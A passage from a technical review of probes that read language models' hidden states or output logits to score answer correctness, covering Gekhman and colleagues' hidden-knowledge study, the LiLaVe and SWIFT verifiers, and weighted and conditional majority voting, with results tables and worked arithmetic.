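On 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. Adding the reference answer to the list tests whether the probe can recognize an answer that the generator almost never gives. This raised the average K* in all 12 combinations when the probe scored the answers, but never when output probability was the score, as one would expect for such unlikely answers.

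Gekhman and colleagues give two figures for how often this happens. In their introduction, they report that on 9% of questions the reference answer outscored every wrong answer although it had never appeared in the samples. Their later, stricter figure of 7.2% counts only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording, the generator gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and K* was 1.

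The condition on probability can hardly explain the difference, because an answer with a probability of 1% has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of never appearing in 1,000 samples. More likely, the 9% includes questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where the reference wording never appeared but another correct wording did. Both figures are shares of all questions. The 7.2% amounts to about one in eight of the questions without a correct sample.

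Luck could explain some of these cases. If a list has k wrong answers, a random ranking puts the true answer first with probability 1/(k + 1). This probability is 17% for five wrong answers and less than 2% for sixty. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1 in the data, so luck probably explains only a small part of the result, mostly on questions with short lists.

A stronger check would add an equally unlikely wrong name and count how often the probe ranks it first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a similar control in a related test that needs no probe. The test gives the model the first token of the correct answer and lets it write the rest. It then compares the result with the results from incorrect first tokens that have the same prior probability and begin answers of the same type.

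Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after the initial text prediction stage may cause the problem by concentrating probability on a few answers or by rewarding fluency over accuracy. They did not test either explanation.

### Selection accuracy and its two limits

They also used the scores to choose one answer per question from the 1,000 samples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Selection rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
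|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority voting | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest output probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Oracle | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

On average, the probe is 2.5 points more accurate than greedy decoding (the reported 12% relative improvement) and 1.7 points more accurate than majority voting on the same samples. Gekhman and colleagues did not include P(True), the strongest external score, in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the probe selects better than a prompt that asks the generator to judge each answer, especially for Llama.

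On 55.7% of questions, the samples contain no correct answer, so no selector could succeed. On the other 44.3%, the samples include a correct answer, but the probe picks one only a little more than half the time, which leaves its accuracy 20.6 points below that of a perfect selector.

Gekhman and colleagues emphasize the correct answers missing from the samples. When they added the true answer to the list, the same probe's accuracy rose by 8.3 points, about 40% of greedy accuracy. (The match with the 40% gap in K is a coincidence.) A real system could not do this, because it would have to know the answer already. Better recognition of the sampled answers could add as many as 20.6 points, more than twice as much. Some of that gain is probably unattainable, because a model that makes a thousand guesses will sometimes hit the right name by chance, and its hidden states may then contain nothing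 that marks the name as correct.

A large gap in K does not necessarily make selection much better. Gemma had the largest gap, at 57%, but the probe improved on majority voting by only 1.1 points. For Llama, with a gap of 14%, the improvement was 1.7 points. One reason is that the gap widens when the external scores rank answers poorly, but selection accuracy depends on the probe's own ranking.

K also depends on how highly a score ranks every correct wording, while selection needs only one correct answer at the top. For example, two correct answers (c) and three wrong ones (w) form six correct-wrong pairs. Ranking them c, w, w, w, c gives a K of 3/6 and selects a correct answer, while ranking them w, c, c, w, w gives a higher K of 4/6 but selects a wrong one.

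Longer lists make selection even harder. If a correct answer has a 90% chance of beating each wrong answer, and these chances are independent, it beats all of 20 wrong answers only 12% of the time (0.9^20). In practice the chances are not independent, because a correct answer with a very high score tends to beat all the others. But even with a K of 0.9, many selections can still be wrong.

### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

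A trained probe could succeed by using facts or patterns it learned from its labels. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that the training and test questions shared no people, products, artists or books, and that their answers did not overlap. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question.

They then trained classifiers on only the text of the question and answer, represented either by weighted word counts or by the average of the token vectors that enter the model's first layer. Some classifiers were linear, and others were neural networks with up to four layers. All of them classified at least 95% of the training examples correctly, but on new questions they scored between 49.1% and 50.9%, where chance was 50%. The probe reached 64.0% in the same test, which used Qwen3-32B, so it is very unlikely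 that memorized facts or simple word patterns explain the probe's accuracy.

The probe's 64% accuracy comes from judging answers one at a time with a single cutoff for all questions, so it can understate how well the probe ranks answers to the same question. In the Volvo example, this procedure would have rejected both correct answers even though the probe ranked them above all the wrong ones.

The safeguards cannot show that the generator can use the information. The probe learns from labels which direction in the space of hidden states goes with correct answers, but later parts of the model may not use that direction. This doesn't matter for choosing among samples, but it does matter for the claim that the model knows the answer in a stronger sense than K measures. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether methods based on internal states reliably show that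 a model encodes a fact. It uses behavioural tests instead, such as cutting off a source text just before the answer and asking the model to complete it. The results also suggest that recall, more than missing knowledge, is the main limit on factual accuracy.

Another possibility is that the hidden states of a different model would work equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model. On full test sets, a model's own states gave no clear advantage. On factual tasks, the models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time, so a probe could predict one model's success from another's.

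When Ashuach and colleagues considered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This supports the view that hidden states carry some information about what a particular model can recall. But these probes read only the question, so we can't tell from this result whether another model's hidden states could rank the thousand answers just as well.

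### Is the knowledge already in the output probabilities?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) present the most direct challenge in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each proposed conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

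Most of that information was also in the outputs. The difference between the logits for YES and NO reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The difference was higher for valid conclusions but positive for all 1,200, so the model always chose YES. Moving the cutoff with a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the logit difference reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, an advantage of 0.008 for the probe. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

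This objection has less force against Gekhman and colleagues than it first appears. They computed P(True) from the logits of two letters, A for correct and B for incorrect, as

P(True) = σ(z_A − z_B)

where z_A and z_B are the two logits. P(True) therefore ranks answers exactly as the logit difference does. A badly placed cutoff doesn't affect K either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. The average gap of 40% is what remained after this comparison.

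The tasks also differ, since the logic problems contain all the information needed to reach the verdict, while the questions about spouses and record labels depend on rare facts stored in the model. Villuri and colleagues point out that their tasks are synthetic and that they tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

Another of their results raises a doubt about P(True) as a baseline. When they asked for arbitrary letters instead of words such as YES and NO, the logit difference of a 4-billion-parameter model sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.03. Gekhman and colleagues also asked for letters in their P(True) prompt, though with a more natural assignment, A for correct. Asking for words might have ranked the answers better and narrowed the gap.

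Evidence from multiple-choice questions supports the existence of a gap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that linear probes identified the correct option more often than the models themselves did, across two model families. The correct answer is always among the options, so failure to sample it cannot explain the gap. However, a model's chosen answers are an easier baseline to beat than the best score computable from its output probabilities.

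*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disputes what such probes detect. It finds that wrong answers based on strong associations come from nearly the same internal processes as correct ones, and argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. If so, a probe should have trouble when a familiar association points to the wrong answer, as B58 does to BMW. Gekhman et al.'s probe ranked that example correctly, but one example is not enough to resolve the dispute.

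### Reasoning before answering

The models in the main experiment answered immediately, but many newer models write out a chain of reasoning first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning lets models produce answers that are otherwise almost impossible to sample. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, and tested them on the same four relations and a second set of factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified.

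Reasoning raised oracle accuracy for all three models on both datasets, and the gain often grew with the number of samples, up to the maximum of 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, oracle accuracy nearly doubled at some sample sizes. Most of the questions need no step-by-step deduction, so the gains more likely come from better recall.

Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-sample accuracy on the four relations rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4%. The content of the reasoning also helped. Most of the improvement in oracle accuracy remained when they switched reasoning off and gave the model only a short list of related facts from its earlier reasoning. But when the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more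 likely to be wrong.

A model may therefore still be able to produce an answer that is missing from 1,000 of its immediate replies. The experiments do not show whether reasoning recovers the answers that a probe would have ranked first.

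## LiLaVe: decision trees on the last tokens of a solution

A probe for trivia questions can read the few tokens that name the person or place, but a worked solution in mathematics may run to hundreds of tokens, and a mistake in any line can spoil the result. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues trained a probe called LiLaVe to score such solutions (*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, ICLR workshop, 2025). They tried using the score to pick the best solution, to weight votes, and to decide when to ask for a revision or for more samples. Picking the highest-scoring solution was the weakest way to choose among samples.

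### Eighty hidden states per solution

The main generator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 32 layers. The problems came from GSM8K, two sets of rewritten GSM8K problems (GSM-Symbolic and the harder GSM-Symbolic-p2), a set of linear equations with one unknown, and MATH, a collection of competition problems.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested where to read the hidden states by taking the first 32 and last 32 tokens of each solution at five layers, spread from the middle of the model to the top. They trained a separate classifier for every combination of layer and token, 320 per dataset. The layer made no clear difference. Classifiers trained on the last tokens had the best AUROC, but even those trained on the first few did better than chance, especially on MATH. The generator has barely started its solution in the first few tokens, so those classifiers were probably measuring how hard the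 question is.

LiLaVe takes the hidden states from the same five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, which gives 80 vectors of 4,096 numbers. It scores each vector with gradient-boosted decision trees. A tree sorts vectors by a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the 512th number is above 0.3. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The solution's score is the average over the 80 vectors. Unlike a linear probe, trees can learn that one number matters only when another is large.

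Unlike the method of Orgad and colleagues, this design also doesn't need a search for the exact answer tokens. Mathematical solutions usually end with the result, so the last 16 tokens will often include it.

### Training on varied samples

Piotrowski and colleagues also tested how the sampling temperature affects the classifier. They trained on GSM8K solutions generated at one temperature and tested on solutions generated at another. The table shows some of their results. Each value is the average AUROC of 16 classifiers.

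| Training temperature | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.6 | Tested at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.742 | 0.777 | 0.872 |
| 0.2 | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.882 |
| 0.6 | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.893 |
| 1.1 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.910 |

Training on varied samples helps, and for tests at the two lower temperatures, most of the gain comes from raising the training temperature from 0 to 0.2. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest this is because the examples are more diverse and because some questions now have both a correct and an incorrect solution. Gekhman and colleagues built such pairs on purpose, to stop a probe from succeeding on question difficulty alone. Some of the gain may also come from having more data, since the training set for temperature 0 had one solution per question and the others had eight.

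The test temperature matters even more. Classifiers trained on solutions sampled at temperature 1.1 reach an AUROC of 0.786 on greedy solutions and 0.910 on solutions sampled at 1.1, probably because mistakes at high temperatures are easier to spot. AUROCs measured at different temperatures are therefore hard to compare. Part of a high AUROC may also come from rejecting garbled solutions, which majority voting mostly discards too, since random mistakes seldom produce the same answer.

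For the final version, they trained on a mixture of five temperatures from 0 to 1.

### Comparison with 8-billion-parameter reward models

Piotrowski and colleagues compared LiLaVe with four other scores. The first, verbalized confidence, is the generator's own rating of its answer from 1 to 10. The second is the sum of the log-probabilities of the last few tokens. They chose the number of tokens that gave the best AUROC on each dataset, which favours this baseline. The other two scores came from reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on solutions by Mistral-7B and the other on solutions by DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B.

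| Score | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic-p2 | Linear equations | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Log-probability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Reward model (Mistral data) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Reward model (DeepSeek data) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

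LiLaVe beats both of the generator's own scores on every benchmark. It beats the reward model with Mistral data on four of the five, and the one with DeepSeek data on two. Its average is 0.86, compared with 0.82 and 0.87 for the reward models.

LiLaVe was trained on about 5,000 examples per benchmark, far fewer than the more than 250,000 used for each reward model. But LiLaVe had the advantage of training on the generator's own solutions to the same kind of problem it would later judge, while the reward models were trained on solutions by other models. A fairer test of data efficiency would train a reward model on the same 5,000 examples. Piotrowski and colleagues also report that LiLaVe transfers well between datasets.

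The LiLaVe paper describes AUROC as directly related to how well a score works for best-of-N selection and weighted voting. This is true of AUROC computed within each question, but the paper's AUROC is pooled across questions, so a good part of the 0.88 on MATH500 could come from telling easy problems from hard ones.

### Voting by score

For the selection tests, Piotrowski and colleagues drew up to 16 samples per question at temperature 1. Weighted majority voting was the most accurate method at every number of samples on all four datasets they used, which excluded GSM8K. Its lead over plain voting was largest on MATH. On the two GSM-Symbolic sets, the lead was small and shrank as the number of samples grew. With more samples, best-of-N selection became less accurate than plain voting.

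Best-of-N selection picks the solution with the highest score, so it answers incorrectly if LiLaVe scores even one wrong solution above every correct one, as happened with the answer 30 in the divisor example. In a weighted vote, such a solution adds at most 1 to its answer's total.

An answer's total in the weighted vote equals its number of votes times its average score. If answer a has n_a votes and an average score of s_a, it beats answer b when

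s_a / s_b > n_b / n_a

In the divisor example, the correct answer had four votes and the most common wrong answer had five, but their average scores were 0.625 and 0.32. The correct answer's average was 1.95 times as high, well above the 1.25 times it needed to win. An answer with 4 votes against 12 would need an average score three times as high. Scores for the same question tend to be similar because they all reflect its difficulty, so weighting mostly decides close votes and ties. These are most common when there are few samples, which may be why the advantage shrank on GSM-Symbolic.

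Later evidence on weighted voting is mixed. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), a probe scores individual reasoning steps, and those scores weight the votes. With 16 samples, this beat plain voting on every benchmark, with probes on two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

However, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports the largest test, which covered seven methods of weighting votes by confidence across eight models and five benchmarks. The weighted vote was not significantly better than the plain one in any of the 280 combinations. The significance test was strict, correcting for the fact that some of so many comparisons would look good by chance. At the usual 5% level, the best of the 280 results would need a p-value below about 0.0002, and a gain of one or two points on a benchmark of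 ordinary size is rarely enough for that.

The same paper reports that weighting almost never changed the answer, and that when it did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting therefore corrected more answers than it spoiled, but it changed too few to matter much. The formula above would predict few changes when scores vary little within a question.

It is less clear how far the result applies to a probe trained on correctness labels. In the paper's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability for an answer meant that it was more likely to be correct when reasoning was switched off, but more likely to be wrong when reasoning was switched on. A fixed rule that gives confident answers more weight would therefore do harm with reasoning on. A trained classifier can learn either pattern from its labels, though it would need new training data whenever the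 setting changed.

### Revising only the solutions that score low

A developer can also ask the generator to check its solution and correct it. Piotrowski and colleagues found that doing this for every solution lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the generator turned many correct solutions into incorrect ones. When they asked for a revision only if LiLaVe's score was below a threshold, accuracy rose considerably on the linear equations and GSM-Symbolic-p2, and a little on the other two datasets. This requires one extra generation for each solution below the threshold.

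Some arithmetic explains why the threshold matters so much. Let p be the probability that a solution is correct, f the chance that a revision fixes an incorrect solution, and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected gain from revising is

(1 − p) × f − p × b

which is positive only when p < f / (f + b). Suppose that revision fixes 10% of incorrect solutions and breaks 40% of correct ones. If 60% of the solutions are correct, revising all of them lowers accuracy by 20 points (0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.20). Revision then pays only for solutions with less than a 20% chance of being correct. Since f and b depend on the task, so does the best threshold. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the four datasets, and a developer has to find it on labelled validation questions.

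No threshold helps much if the generator can't fix its mistakes. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a similar experiment in which retrying after the probe's warnings lowered accuracy by 3% because of false alarms. Even a perfect probe would have helped little, because the generator rarely fixed its mistakes. When the researchers used the true labels to retry only incorrect solutions, accuracy rose by just 1%.

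### Sampling more only when the first score is low

Drawing fresh samples avoids part of this problem, since the generator starts again instead of editing its own mistake. In conditional majority voting, the generator first produces one greedy solution. If LiLaVe's score reaches the threshold, that solution is final. Otherwise, the generator produces n more at temperature 1, and the method returns the most common answer.

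If a share q of the questions falls below the threshold and each of those gets n extra samples, conditional voting uses 1 + qn samples per question on average. With 1,000 questions, q = 30% and n = 32, that is 10,600 samples, compared with 32,000 for a full vote. Piotrowski and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 256. On the linear equations and GSM-Symbolic, conditional voting was more accurate than plain voting with the same total number of samples. This held over a wide range of totals, most clearly at the lower ones. The best combination of threshold and n changed with the total.

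Deciding which problems deserve more samples is easier for a probe than choosing among ten solutions to one problem, because it only has to compare solutions to different problems. Pooled AUROC measures this ability, and a probe that had learned nothing except difficulty could still do well. LiLaVe's score does seem to carry information about difficulty. In early experiments, the lower the score of the first solution, the more the answers in later samples disagreed. Piotrowski and colleagues also suggest using the score to set the number of extra samples for each question.

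However, difficulty alone is an imperfect guide to when extra samples help. They help when the greedy answer is wrong but the correct answer is the most common one among the samples. If the generator nearly always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the score may be low and the extra samples wasted.

A similar method works without hidden states. In *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure confidence by how concentrated the generator's token predictions were in the least certain parts of a solution. If confidence is high enough, they accept the first solution. If not, they draw more samples, give confident ones extra weight, and stop once the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. One version sets the threshold without correctness labels, by splitting the questions' confidence scores into a high and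 a low group.

With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on GSM8K, the version with labels used 71% less compute than a vote over 16 samples, with 92.0% accuracy instead of 92.1%. But an older rule that ignores confidence and stops once one answer is far enough ahead in the count saved 62.5% and kept accuracy at 92.1%. On MATH500, the savings were 49% with confidence and 43% without. Most of the benefit in these tests came from stopping early when the samples agreed. Piotrowski and colleagues compared conditional voting only with votes of a fixed size, so counting votes as they arrive might also provide part of LiLaVe's saving.

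## SWIFT: a linear scorer against billion-parameter reward models

SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique) reads every token of a solution at every layer, where LiLaVe reads only the last 16 tokens, and it learns how much weight to give each one. Guo, Wu and Yu (2025) presented an early version at a workshop in *Reward Inside the Model*, under the name ELHSR (Efficient Linear Hidden State Reward). In the longer paper on SWIFT, Guo and colleagues report that it chooses correct solutions more often than reward models with over 20,000 times as many parameters. However, most of those reward models weren't trained on the generators' own solutions, and the paper doesn't compare SWIFT with majority voting.

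### A gate and a reward for every token

For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t. A linear map then turns this vector into two numbers:

a_t = u·h_t + c

r_t = w·h_t + b

The second number, r_t, is the token's reward. The first becomes a gate, g_t = σ(a_t), which lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the token counts. The solution's score is the average reward, weighted by the gates:

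R = (g_1 r_1 + … + g_T r_T) / (g_1 + … + g_T)

where T is the number of tokens. Training fits u, w, c and b with the usual cross-entropy loss, using σ(R) as the predicted probability that the solution is correct. Nobody labels individual tokens, so SWIFT has to learn the gates and rewards from the correctness of whole solutions.

For example, a solution to the divisor problem might consist of three tokens: "so", "6" and the end-of-response marker. The values are invented.

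| Token | a_t | Gate g_t | Reward r_t | g_t × r_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −2 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| End marker | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | −1.76 |
| Total | | 1.50 | | −1.78 |

The score is R = −1.78 / 1.50 = −1.19, which corresponds to a 23% chance of being correct. Without the gate, the average reward would be 0.33 and the chance 58%, because the misleading reward for "so" would count as much as each of the other two.

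If all the gates are equal, R equals the output of an ordinary linear probe on the average token vector. On MATH with 16 samples per question, the gate raised selection accuracy by 4.4, 3.2 and 1.2 percentage points for the three generators.

SWIFT reads the output of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and the input to the first one. That makes 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 135,168 numbers per token. Each number has one weight for the gate and one for the reward, so with the two constants SWIFT has 270,338 parameters. The six reward models in the comparison have between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

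The task may need even fewer than 270,000 parameters. Guo and colleagues reduced the count to about 33,000 by using only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32. With 16 samples, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 59.0% on MATH and from 77.0% to 76.8% on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but rose from 89.6% to 90.8% on GSM8K.

SWIFT's preliminary experiment trained a simple linear classifier on the hidden states of each MATH solution, averaged at one layer. The classifier labelled about 80% of solutions correctly, whichever layer was used. The early layers have done little processing, so their averages mostly reflect which words and symbols a solution contains. This suggests that some of the accuracy came from the topic or style of the solutions. The experiment did not test whether the classifier could rank solutions to the same problem.

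### Which tokens determine the score

Guo and colleagues print several solutions with the most influential tokens marked. In one GSM8K problem, Carla downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. The answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Llama-3.1-8B counted only the remaining 60% of the file after the restart, then added 40, 20 and 60 to get 100 instead of 120.

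SWIFT gave this solution a score of −7.14. The largest negative contributions (g_t × r_t) were −18.69 at the end marker and −10.55 at the "100" in the sum. The first "remaining", where the solution fails to account for the download starting over, contributed only −1.72. In the other examples too, the tokens with the most influence were mostly numbers, mathematical symbols, the end marker, and words that introduce the final answer, such as "answer" and "boxed".

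This fits the LiLaVe result that the last tokens are the most informative. The hidden state at the end marker can contain information from the whole solution, so a large negative value there does not show where the mistake is.

### Results with 16 samples

Guo and colleagues tested three generators: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. For each generator and dataset, they trained a separate SWIFT scorer on 6,000 questions with eight solutions each and tested it on 500 other questions. They sampled at temperature 1 and cut off solutions at 1,024 tokens.

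The six datasets were MATH, GSM8K, AQuA-RAT, Imbue Code Comprehension, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and CoinFlip (yes/no questions about a coin that people may or may not flip). The table gives the accuracy of best-of-16 selection, in percent, on the first five. The "best of six" column gives the highest accuracy in each row among six off-the-shelf reward models. The next column is for one of those six, Eurus-7B, after Guo and colleagues trained it further on SWIFT's training data.

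| Dataset | Generator | Best of six | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 48.4 | 47.0 | 54.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 53.0 | 59.4 |
| | Ministral-8B | 59.0 | 57.2 | 61.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 81.8 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| | Ministral-8B | 91.2 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| AQuA-RAT | Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0 | 72.8 | 77.0 |
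| | Ministral-8B | 71.2 | 71.8 | 75.8 |
| Imbue Code | Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 54.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| | Ministral-8B | 74.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.2-3B | 71.6 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 | 79.4 | 82.4 |
| | Ministral-8B | 78.2 | 81.4 | 88.0 |

On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, a single sample is right 47.2% of the time. SWIFT raises this by 12.2 points and the fine-tuned Eurus-7B by 5.8. SWIFT beats the best off-the-shelf reward model in 14 of the 15 rows and ties it in the other. This comparison is demanding because a developer wouldn't know in advance which of the six reward models would do best.

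Some of the margins are too small to mean much. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. SWIFT's 0.2-point lead on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B is one question, and the fine-tuned Eurus-7B beats SWIFT there by eight questions. The fine-tuned Eurus-7B is also slightly ahead on HellaSwag with Llama-3.2-3B. On CoinFlip, SWIFT averages 93.3% and the fine-tuned Eurus-7B 93.2% across generators and sample counts.

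### A reward model with the same training data

Like LiLaVe, SWIFT trains on the generator's own solutions to the kind of question it will judge. The off-the-shelf reward models were not trained on the generator's solutions, although the training of at least four of them involved MATH and GSM8K. The fine-tuned Eurus-7B was trained on those solutions, so it is the fairer comparison.

Averaged over the 15 rows, SWIFT leads the original Eurus-7B by 14.2 points and the version fine-tuned on SWIFT's training data by 4.7, so fine-tuning removes two-thirds of the advantage. The most extreme case is AQuA-RAT with Ministral-8B, where a single sample is correct 56.6% of the time. Choosing among samples with the original Eurus-7B lowered accuracy to 34.6%, but fine-tuning raised it to 71.8%, close to SWIFT's 75.8%.

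Formatting may explain some of the improvement. The AQuA-RAT prompt required solutions to end with a single letter in a box, and any other ending would count as incorrect. An off-the-shelf reward model may give a higher score to a well-argued solution that breaks this rule. SWIFT and the fine-tuned Eurus-7B could learn the rule from the correctness labels. Guo and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from formatting.

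The remaining lead of 4.7 points could mean that hidden states contain useful information that the text lacks, but it could also be due to the light fine-tuning. To save resources, Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, here of rank 4. On MATH, this changed the accuracy of Eurus-7B by only 0.1 points on average. Either the model had already learned most of what it could from MATH in its original training, or the fine-tuning was too weak.

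Another way to test this would be to train a SWIFT scorer on the hidden states that a different model computes while reading the solution. If it did equally well, the advantage would come from the training method, not from anything specific to the generator. A similar test by Ashuach and colleagues showed no generator-specific advantage in mathematics, but their probes read only the question.

The choice of loss function made little difference. Besides cross-entropy, Guo and colleagues tried the DPO loss, which compares a correct solution with an incorrect one:

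−log σ(R_correct − R_incorrect)

If both solutions answer the same question, DPO has the same benefit as the training pairs of Gekhman and colleagues. Yet with 16 samples on MATH, the average accuracy was 58.3% with DPO and 58.5% with cross-entropy. One possible reason for the similar results is that the training data already had eight solutions per question, often both correct and incorrect ones, so cross-entropy also trained the scorer to tell them apart.

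All the models in this comparison are old by late-2026 standards. The strongest off-the-shelf reward model on MATH, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first among models of its size in October 2024. None of the generators writes the long chains of reasoning that newer models do, and a limit of 1,024 tokens would cut most of those chains short.

### No comparison with majority voting

The July 2025 version of the paper doesn't include majority voting. It would have been easy to add, because a program can compare the answers in all six datasets and Guo and colleagues had already generated up to 64 solutions per question. Without that comparison, the tables show that SWIFT is better than certain reward models, but not that a developer needs a trained scorer.

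Beating the reward models doesn't show that SWIFT beats plain voting, since the reward models may lose to voting too. SWIFT's gain of 12.2 points on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than the gain Wang and colleagues got on GSM8K from voting alone. Also with Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-N selection with LiLaVe fell behind plain voting as the number of samples grew. SWIFT uses more of the solution than LiLaVe does, so it may do better.

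Yu, Wang and colleagues did compare their method, TrajSelector, with majority voting. TrajSelector uses the generator's hidden states to score the steps of a solution, and with 32 samples it was 4.61% more accurate than voting. So a scorer that uses hidden states can beat voting, but TrajSelector's scorer is a language model with 600 million parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as SWIFT has.

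Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT only for best-of-N selection, but its scores could also weight each sample's vote, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did with the generator's own confidence. Guo and colleagues' tables don't include oracle accuracy, so it is unclear how many correct solutions SWIFT missed.

### Cost of scoring a solution

In measurements by Guo and colleagues, SWIFT needed orders of magnitude less time and fewer arithmetic operations than the reward models to score a solution. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations to read a 500-token solution. SWIFT needs about 270 million, or 30,000 times fewer.

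SWIFT reduces the computation of the whole system by much less, because the generator still has to write the solution. A generator with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations for 500 tokens, about as many as a reward model of the same size. Replacing that reward model with SWIFT therefore cuts the total by about half. The reduction in time is probably less than half, since a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished solution at once, while the generator has to produce them one by one.

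*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* describes a method that reduces the computation needed for generation itself. It compares the samples' internal states early on, continues the most promising sample and stops the others. It needs no reward model, but it has to choose before any solution is complete.

SWIFT also takes little compute only if the system reads the hidden states during generation. At two bytes per number, the states for a 500-token solution take up 135 MB, and those for 48,000 training solutions of that length would need 6.5 TB. According to the project's GitHub page (aster2024, *SWIFT*), a memory-saving training mode instead feeds the saved solutions through the generator again, which can be slower. A system that did this for every new solution would use about as much compute as a reward model of the generator's size.

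SWIFT need not store every token's hidden states, because its score is a ratio of two sums. As the generator writes each token, a program can add g_t × r_t to one running total and g_t to another, then discard that token's hidden states. This requires software that gives access to hidden states during generation.

### A version that reads output logits

Because many companies keep their models' hidden states private, Guo and colleagues also trained a version of SWIFT on the output logits. The table shows its accuracy in percent with 16 samples, averaged over the three generators.

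| Scorer | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 52.4 | 89.1 | 70.4 |
| SWIFT on logits | 53.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 |
| SWIFT on hidden states | 58.5 | 89.7 | 74.4 |

The logit version scores 2.7 to 5.3 points lower than the full version, but it still scores slightly higher than the fine-tuned reward model on two of the three datasets.

Most transformers compute their logits by multiplying the final hidden state (after rescaling) by a fixed matrix. Any weighted sum of the logits is therefore also a weighted sum of the numbers in that hidden state, so a linear scorer on the logits can't learn anything that a linear scorer on the final layer couldn't.

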